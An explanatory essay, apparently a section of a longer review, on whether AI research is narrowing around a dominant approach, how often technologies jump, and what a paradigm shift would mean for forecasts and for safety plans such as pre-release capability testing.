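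#### What counts as an idea

For their main result, Lu and colleagues treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun is "stable" in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It is new the first time it becomes stable, and dead once it has gone three years in a row without being stable. An invented example shows how the rule works:

| Year | Papers using the noun | Stable? | Status |
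|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | No | Not yet an idea |
| 2017 | 12 | Yes | New |
| 2018 | 40 | Yes | Active |
| 2019 | 15 | No, because 2020 has only 6 | Active |
| 2020 | 6 | No | Active |
| 2021 | 4 | No | Dead |

If the noun became stable again later, it would come back to life.

The proportion of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then declined each time. More ideas also died out, sometimes after a delay. AI consistently had more new ideas and fewer dead ones than the rest of computer science, where the rate of new ideas fell below its pre-2012 level.

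Lu and colleagues then fitted an S-curve to the number of active ideas in each period:

active ideas = *n*₀ + *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t* is the year, *n*₀ is the starting level, *K* is the amount of growth the new approach makes possible, *r* is the speed of growth and *t*₀ is the year when growth begins to slow. To represent exhaustion, Lu and colleagues multiplied the curve after a certain year by a factor that shrinks exponentially. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, *n*₀ + *K*, but the number of ideas then fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. After 2022 the number began to bend downwards before it had reached a new ceiling. They conclude that each breakthrough exhausts its ideas faster than the last and uses up variety that the next one might need.

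They found similar waves in structural biology. The number of new ideas rose as cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, reached near-atomic resolution. It started to fall before *Nature Methods* chose the technique as its method of the year in late 2015. A smaller rise began around AlphaFold's first contest in 2018. The number of active ideas grew much more than the number of new ones, probably because AlphaFold let biologists return to proteins they had nearly given up on. A dominant approach can therefore revive neglected research as well as displace it.

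### Other measurements of narrowing

Klinger and colleagues had studied AI preprints up to August 2020. They used a computer program to sort words into topics and measured the variety of research in several ways. One measure, named after Rao and Stirling, takes into account both how evenly papers are spread and how different the topics are:

diversity = Σ *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ

where *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of two topics, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them and the sum covers every ordered pair. Two unrelated topics (*d* = 1) with half the papers each score 0.5. If one has 90 per cent of the papers, the score falls to 0.18. If the split is even but the topics are closely related (*d* = 0.2), it is only 0.1.

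On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. The result was broadly the same in a sample of 1,000 papers from each year. This check matters because AI was growing so quickly that 60 per cent of the papers studied dated from after 2018. Lu and colleagues varied the number of keywords per paper but do not report a test with equal numbers of papers from each year.

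Both studies show a change around 2017, but their results differ for the years before it. In Klinger's data, the variety of topics increased between 2012 and 2017, while deep learning was taking over machine learning. The new methods worked on images, speech and text, so researchers could apply them to many more problems. A field's methods can therefore become less varied even as it studies a wider range of subjects, and a count of topics or nouns mixes the two changes.

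Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than other institutions. They published relatively more on advertising, recommendations and graphics processors, and less on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning. But MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the institutions with the narrowest range, along with Google and Microsoft, so moving research from companies to leading universities would not necessarily make it more varied. The estimates for individual institutions are very uncertain.

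A field may also narrow because it is large, even without a dominant approach. In a 2021 study, Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 90 million papers from many sciences. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist, summarises their argument that as a field publishes more, it becomes harder for new papers to attract attention and harder to challenge the established canon. AI grew enormously while deep learning was taking over, so its size may explain part of the concentration since 2017. But AI was already large when Transformers replaced recurrent networks within a few years, so size did not protect the established method in that case.

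### Is AI running out of ideas?

New nouns are a poor measure of new ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words in computer science long before 2017, so the transformer, a major invention of that year, would not count as new under its own name. The measure also makes the opposite error, since "Covid" would count as a new idea in 2020. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases instead of single nouns, which reduces this problem, but a phrase can still be a new name for an old method.

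We would also expect a surge followed by a decline if nothing were running out, because a breakthrough produces a burst of new terms that people then use. The evidence for exhaustion has to come from the falls below the ceiling, which are weakly supported. The fitted curve has six adjustable parameters, but there are only about six yearly observations from 2012 to 2017. A curve that flexible can follow almost any path through so few points, so it can't establish that the second fall was steeper than the first.

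The apparent decline in the latest period is even less reliable. A noun counts as stable in 2025 only if it appears in ten papers in 2026, but the data end in December 2025. New ideas from 2025 are therefore missing, which alone would make growth look slower. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion.

Much of the relevant research is also missing from published papers. Koch and Peterson note that leading company laboratories such as OpenAI only occasionally submit their work for publication. A method a company develops in secret looks the same in these data as one nobody is working on. The missing research could make AI look narrower or more varied than it is. Klinger and colleagues expect that the missing research is mostly applied, which would have lowered their estimate of diversity.

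More fundamentally, the keyword measure depends on shares, while recombination depends on how many ideas people still know well enough to use. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 while the share working on an older approach falls from 20 to 4 per cent. The field becomes much more concentrated, but the number of people working on the older approach doubles from 200 to 400. Publications on support vector machines and other displaced methods stayed roughly steady after 2012 for much the same reason. Lu and colleagues' own count of active ideas reached a higher maximum after each breakthrough.

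Measured capabilities improved faster from 2024, when the current approach was supposedly running out of improvements. This is strong evidence that it had not run out, but weaker evidence about the next approach, because a field could progress quickly while neglecting the research its next approach will need. Still, new approaches have kept arriving. The Transformer came five years after AlexNet, ChatGPT five years after that, and the first prominent reasoning model less than two years later. People can disagree about which of these count as breakthroughs, but the gaps between them have not grown. Reasoning models also drew on reinforcement learning, an older line of work that had continued even as the field rushed to pretraining.

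Some researchers are nevertheless convinced that a dominant approach harms research. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that "homogeneity kills research", though they offer no measurement of this effect. They think LLMs are stuck at a local optimum, partly because errors accumulate as a model writes. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, the chance of *n* correct steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1 per cent, a model would complete 100 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time. But the formula assumes that models never notice and correct their mistakes, and reasoning models often do. Reducing *e* to 0.1 per cent also raises the figure to 90 per cent. LLMs can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2024, so this argument has become less persuasive. One of the four, Yann LeCun,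 has long promoted an alternative to LLMs.

### Benchmarks and the case for concentration

One advantage of concentration is that researchers who share the same tools and tests can quickly check a result and build on it. Koch and Peterson compare AI research to a farm with a single crop, which can be extremely productive even though it is less varied. They conclude that the field made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up much of their freedom to choose their own goals, which challenges the common belief that science needs undirected exploration.

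The benchmarks behind this monoculture originally helped an unfashionable method. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the Pentagon's research agency, proposed that teams compete for funding by transcribing speech that their programs had not processed before. The first contest, in 1987, had only two entries. A hidden Markov model, an approach that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the following year, and the hidden Markov model won easily. For the next 25 years several kinds of method competed on such tests. Benchmarks can therefore help a rival that already outperforms the dominant approach, but not one that needs years of work before it can compete.

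The statistician David Donoho goes further, arguing that the contests mattered more than deep learning did. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he attributes rapid progress to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that anyone can run, and competing on a common task with a public ranking. Teams need shared data to compare their methods and shared code to build on the winner's work. He thinks the lack of shared code was a weakness of Netflix's $1 million contest to predict film ratings. The common task gives researchers a single number to improve.

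Donoho points out that, over several decades, contests brought programs for recognising faces, fingerprints, irises and voices from poor results to human level, and that these programs used various technologies that came before deep learning. He also cites research suggesting that a simpler and more explainable design could have matched AlexNet's improvement in 2012. He thinks that if such a design had won, it would have attracted the money and improved in much the same way. On this view, replacing one approach with another hardly affects the pace of progress.

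Shared contests probably raised the pace under every approach, but they can't explain the differences between approaches. On the same texts, neural translation systems improved much faster than statistical ones, and Transformers gained more than recurrent networks from each increase in computation. Donoho could reply that people had put more effort into the winning designs, and nobody can test what would have happened if the money had gone elsewhere. Capabilities also sped up after 2024, when leading companies were keeping much of their code and data private. That doesn't fit his theory well, although researchers within a company can still share everything with each other.

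### Proposed remedies

Donoho advises sharing everything as quickly as possible, while Zollman's model suggests that this is sometimes a mistake. Both can be right about different stages of research. Fast sharing helps a community improve a method already known to work, and it is most dangerous when the evidence about a new method is still thin. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions work by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer, for example by slowing the spread of information. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that such measures can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. It favours options such as having funders coordinate who studies what, which creates variety without hiding results.

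Lu and colleagues want to give prolific researchers less authority to judge research and people with novel ideas more. They particularly criticise reciprocal reviewing, which requires people who submit more papers to review more. In their simulation, 5 of 100 scientists submit about 20 papers each per round and the others about 2. When the rule is applied at moderate strength, and before the program matches reviewers to topics, those five are assigned about 31 per cent of the reviewing instead of 5 per cent. Accepted papers then cluster around the five scientists' preferences.

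The simulation's outcome follows largely from its assumptions. The model measures quality by distance from the author's expertise, but its simulated reviewers penalise distance from their own taste 7.5 times as heavily. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as proof that the effect is possible, not as a prediction, and say that too little time has passed to test the policy on real conferences.

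Klinger and colleagues support public action to preserve variety but warn of problems with information, incentives and scale. A government can't easily tell which neglected approach deserves support, and companies can outspend it on the dominant one. However, in the earlier example of a new approach that reaches its ceiling, a small group that had kept improving a third approach shortened the standstill from eleven years to about five. A large field could support several such groups with only a small share of its researchers.

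There is little direct evidence that any of these remedies brings breakthroughs sooner. The biomedical study of scientists who died early comes closest. It found that outsiders wrote more highly cited papers after a dominant figure died, but did not produce more research overall. The few people who kept working on neural networks after 1970 are the best-known example of a neglected approach that later succeeded. The AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, whom Klinger and colleagues quote, hopes his own methods will eventually succeed too, although "it might take another couple decades". Nobody has counted the groups that kept an unpopular idea alive for just as long and never found a use for it.

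## What replacement implies for forecasts of AI progress

Anyone who forecasts AI capabilities by extending a trend assumes that today's approach will keep improving, or that its successor will continue the trend. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a successor would do so. Some expect the next replacement to look much like earlier ones, while others expect a jump in capabilities that leaves almost no time to prepare.

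### A steeper slope or a sudden jump

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for smooth replacement in a 2022 online exchange. He wrote that faster-improving methods usually start out worse than existing ones, then overtake them and speed up progress, at least for a while. The best available performance starts rising faster when the new method overtakes the old one, but it does not jump at that point.

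Christiano's critics pointed to the switch from horses to cars. Breeders have made horses perhaps a quarter faster since the mid-nineteenth century, but a forecast of transport or warfare based on that trend would have been badly wrong. Christiano replied that there were many bad cars before there were good ones. One critic thought this made the change more abrupt, because a method that is behind gets little money and attention, and so has a lot of room to improve once people switch to it.

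Suppose an old approach scores 60 and gains 2 points a year, while a neglected one scores 40 and gains 6. After five years, both score 70. Everyone then moves to the new approach, which starts to gain 20 points a year. A year later the best score is 90, a gain that would have taken the old approach ten years. Monthly tests would show a steep but continuous climb, while yearly tests would show something very like a jump. Both sides can accept this mechanism, but they disagree about how much faster progress becomes.

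New approaches in AI have mostly produced modest measured increases in the pace of progress. Progress became roughly two to three times as fast when neural networks were adopted in image recognition and translation, and sped up by a similar factor with reasoning models. The measured gain from the Transformer was much larger, but it grew over several years as budgets increased.

Another participant in the exchange pointed out that a new algorithm can bring an enormous gain at once. A simple way to sort *n* items takes about *n*² steps, while a better one takes about *n* log₂ *n*, or about 50,000 times fewer for a million items. Christiano replied that in most areas people find a fairly good algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly. He guessed that big jumps account for about 10 per cent of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, on problems people care about. The participant conceded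 that performance changes more smoothly than ideas do, because it takes money and work to turn an idea into performance.

Even when performance improves smoothly, its effects can be abrupt. In an earlier debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a forerunner with 95 per cent of a technology need not have even 10 per cent of its impact. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the biological machinery of the human brain but have not built spacecraft. He also wrote that AlphaFold2 was good enough to start replacing experiments, while the first AlphaFold was not. The effect has been less dramatic than he suggested, since laboratories have kept determining protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate. His point still holds for tasks that require near-perfect reliability.

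### How often jumps have happened

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 technological trends for sudden jumps. AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it was a clear break from a well-established trend.

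Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, produced large, robust jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress, or 16 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

This is close to Christiano's guess, but AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are more like an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, looked at 50 technologies and found big discontinuities in 12. Its author estimated that about 4 of the 50 would meet the stricter standard, and a commenter replied that even this might be too high.

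The kind of measure also matters. Of the 39 large jumps, including the less robust ones, 32 were in features of products, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship. A builder with enough money can choose to break such a record. None of the six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its job had a large jump, and those trends are closer to what AI benchmarks try to measure.

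Neither AI trend in the survey contained a jump as large as ten years of progress at the previous rate. The best chess programs improved without one from 1984 to 2018. On ImageNet, the lowest error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011 and by 9.4 in 2012, so AlexNet represented almost four years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of about three years. However, the previous rate is based on only two contests.

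Some of the changes in slope were much greater than those in AI:

| Trend | What changed | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubled every 104 years | Doubled every 43 years |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 jet, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Highest superconducting temperature | A new compound, 1987 | 0.41 degrees a year | 5.7 degrees a year |
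| Land speed record | Jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |

A forecaster who rules out jumps therefore still has to allow for progress becoming eight or even ninety times faster. But these cases were selected, and the land speed record had been almost flat before jets, so nearly any success would have looked like a huge acceleration.

### A successor that needs far less computation

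In 2025, Steven Byrnes described a much more abrupt replacement. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, to come from a different kind of learning algorithm and never from LLMs. His main evidence is the human brain. People invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design, which is simple enough for a rather small genome to specify. Nobody knows how the cortex learns, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

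Byrnes guesses that training such a system would take a thousandth of the computation used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this would be about 2 × 10²². Academic and company researchers have already used more than that to compare xLSTM with Transformers. Byrnes also thinks that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years.

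The new approach would stay obscure until then because of how it learns. LLMs become useful early by imitating human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go from scratch, so most of the difficult research would come before it could do anything that LLMs can't. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom arrive suddenly, many years after they could have been invented. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases.

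One critic replied that an inefficient version of the new algorithm would come first, and that companies would run it on their largest computers more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Companies would also combine it with LLMs, which would make the change more gradual. The critic estimated from Go programs that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. AI budgets have grown by much more than that since 2010, but a laboratory would still need time to make such an increase.

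Another commenter argued that evolution proceeds by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. But engineers may copy the parts in a different order. Steam engines developed gradually from cruder machines, yet someone copying a modern one piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in place.

Earlier replacements in AI favour the critics. Speech researchers put neural networks inside the old recognisers, and translation researchers used them to choose among an older system's candidate translations, before neural networks could do either task alone. Byrnes replies that imitation would hold back a brain-like learner, so the two would not combine well. The brain shows that a better algorithm exists, but it is much weaker evidence about whether researchers will find it all at once. Nobody has yet demonstrated even a weak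 version of the algorithm that would let us check his estimate of the computation it needs.

### Estimating when the next shift will come

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander addresses the argument that AI is far from human-level general intelligence because it needs a new paradigm. He thinks the new paradigm would probably still use neural networks and deep learning, so reaching human-level general intelligence might take only one more shift as large as the Transformer.

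To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. If the last shift came *t* years ago,

chance of no shift in the next *s* years = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

The Transformer appeared nine years before he wrote. The chance of no comparable shift for another nine years is 9/18, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of no shift for another three years is 9/12, so the chance of one within that time is 25 per cent. For a shift as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, and the chance of one reaches 25 per cent after about five years.

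*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the effect can arise even if the risk of ending is constant, as long as we don't know how large that risk is. The formula follows if we assume that shifts arrive at a constant rate *λ* and treat every rate as equally likely. The chance of no shift in *T* years is e^(−*λT*), and adding this up over all rates gives 1/*T*. Given that *t* years have passed without a shift, the chance of another *s* years without one is 1/(*t* + *s*) divided by 1/*t*, which is *t*/(*t* + *s*).

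The rule's weakness is that we know more than it assumes. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, examined the same formula as Gott's rule and concluded that it applies only when nothing suggests a typical time scale. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series for 79 years, and the rule gave them a 10 per cent chance of winning by 2005. Treating all 30 major-league teams as equally likely to win each year gives 26 per cent. The White Sox did win in 2005. One result proves little, but a forecaster who knew the number of teams had no reason to leave it out of the estimate.

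In Alexander's list of landmark AI discoveries, the Transformer came seven years after deep learning. The average gap across the whole list, from 1967 to 2024, is about 14 years, though the list includes smaller steps such as chatbots. The table compares his estimate with constant rates based on these two gaps.

| Chance of a shift within | Lindy's Law, nine years after the last | One every 7 years | One every 14 years |
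|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 35% | 19% |
| 9 years | 50% | 72% | 47% |
| 27 years | 75% | 98% | 85% |

Alexander's figure for the next three years is therefore reasonable under different assumptions. His rule is less reliable over longer periods, where it gives a one in four chance that the Transformer will have no comparable successor for 27 years. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Someone who thinks another shift the size of reasoning models would be enough could count from 2024, which gives a median wait of two years.

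A new approach can also take years to displace older ones after it is invented. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, and most of the algorithms for neural networks existed decades before neural networks became dominant. Alexander replies that most of those five years went into scaling up, which companies now have the computers to do quickly. He thinks companies will avoid risky alternatives as long as LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, and then progress at the old rate.

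That last forecast is the most optimistic part of his argument. It assumes that at least one idea is nearly ready, but a neglected approach may need years of work before it catches up. A successor may also never come, as happened with airspeed records. Astral Codex Ten recounts that several generations of engines raised the record to about 3,500 km/h, and then nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation. AI companies have far stronger commercial reasons to continue.

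### What protects the current approach

Google DeepMind researchers argued in April 2025 that the current paradigm will probably remain dominant for the foreseeable future. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give three reasons why a rival would struggle:

- Companies have trained people and built data centres for the current approach. The cost of training a leading system grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024.
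- While the approach keeps improving, alternatives are riskier investments that take longer to pay off, and switching could make existing equipment and skills worthless.
- The researchers know of no alternative that comes close to matching its results.

Shah and colleagues also report the counterargument that rising costs make a cheaper method more attractive. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the cost of a training run rises from $100 million to $8 billion in five years. A method that needed a tenth of the computation would save $90 million at the start of that period and $7.2 billion at the end. They still expect most investment to stay with the current approach.

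Their claim covers less than it seems to, because they define the paradigm broadly enough to include any approach that uses growing computation and data for learning and search. On this definition, the Transformer's replacement of recurrent networks and the arrival of reasoning models were both changes within the paradigm. Their examples of a rival paradigm are systems that hardly learn and computer copies of human minds. Someone can therefore accept the claim and still expect another design to displace LLMs soon.

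Investment in hardware protects an approach only from rivals that can't use the same machines. Neural networks ran on chips built for video games, and the revived recurrent networks run on hardware bought for Transformers. A successor that also needs large amounts of parallel arithmetic could use today's data centres, as Alexander expects, but one that needs different chips would face the barrier that Shah and colleagues describe. Expertise is a weaker barrier. Most ImageNet teams adopted neural networks within a year of AlexNet, though many used them badly at first.

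### Safety methods built for the current approach

Safety researchers would also have to retrain after a paradigm shift. Shah and colleagues say that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and that they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach. If progress stalled instead, their methods would become less useful, but there would also be less need for them.

Shah and colleagues' safety plan depends on AI abilities growing fairly smoothly as developers add computation, data and research. If they do, engineers can test a safety method on today's models and find its flaws before models become much more capable. Shah and colleagues cite AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare, but accept that a big enough paradigm shift could make this record a poor guide.

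Other parts of the plan depend on how the systems learn. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, which works less well if the model keeps learning afterwards. In Byrnes's scenario, an AI might fail a test and later work out how to do the same task. If thousands of groups had enough computing power to train the technology, governments could no longer control it by watching a few huge data centres. Restrictions on which files and networks a system can use would probably still work, because they don't depend on how the system works internally.

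Byrnes concludes that people should do the safety research before the new approach looks important, but it is hard to choose what to study. He studies the brain because he expects the new approach to resemble it. A researcher who prepares for the wrong approach may learn little that applies to the one that succeeds.

### When AI does the research

Past replacements all depended on people, who take months or years to learn a new method and tend to publish less in the meantime. AI systems could lose much less time and output to retraining, because a company has to teach a new method to only one model and can then run many copies of it.

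AI researchers would not remove every delay in switching to a new approach. Suppose the switch takes a year, of which people spend eight months learning the approach and four months waiting for experiments. If AI researchers learn ten times as fast, the switch still takes almost five months. Some methods show their advantage only at large scale, so even a thousand AI researchers testing every neglected idea on small models could reject the best one. Experiments may therefore take up a growing share of the time.

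AI could help most with dormant approaches that left papers and code behind. A model can read old papers that few people still know, rewrite the programs for modern chips and repeat the experiments. Unusual ideas now require a lot of extra programming because the shared tools don't support them, and using AI to write the code would reduce that disadvantage. But models learn about AI research mostly from writing about the dominant approach, so they may favour it, as researchers do.

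The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Research done by AI systems may explain much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's pretraining recovered quickly after a period of neglect, but no one has separated AI's contribution from other causes in either case. METR had models design evaluations, and none of them seemed useful to its staff. Choosing which forgotten idea deserves a large experiment seems more like designing evaluations than like programming.

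Byrnes expected LLMs to remain research tools like software libraries and search engines, and not to find the next paradigm by themselves. An OpenAI model has since produced groundbreaking mathematics, which weakens that comparison. However, a mathematical proof is much easier to check than a proposal for a new kind of AI.

Whether AI research speeds itself up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Shah and colleagues use a model in which *A* is the efficiency of AI software and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers:

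growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Here *λ* measures how much extra research effort helps, and *β* how much harder each improvement is than the last. If *λ*/*β* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. The best estimate cited for this ratio, from computer chess, is 0.83. At that value, with *λ* set to 1, each doubling would take about 15 per cent longer than the last. Estimates for other kinds of software are mostly above 1, but too uncertain to establish whether the ratio exceeds 1. The model also leaves out the computation that experiments need, so it overestimates growth.

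If improvements to the current approach become harder to find, AI systems that do research would reach that point sooner, and companies would then have more reason to try something else. Until then, companies may assign most of these systems to the approach that already works, as they do with human researchers. Alexander expects AI researchers to bring the next paradigm sooner than Lindy's Law predicts, but they could also keep LLMs improving long enough to postpone it.
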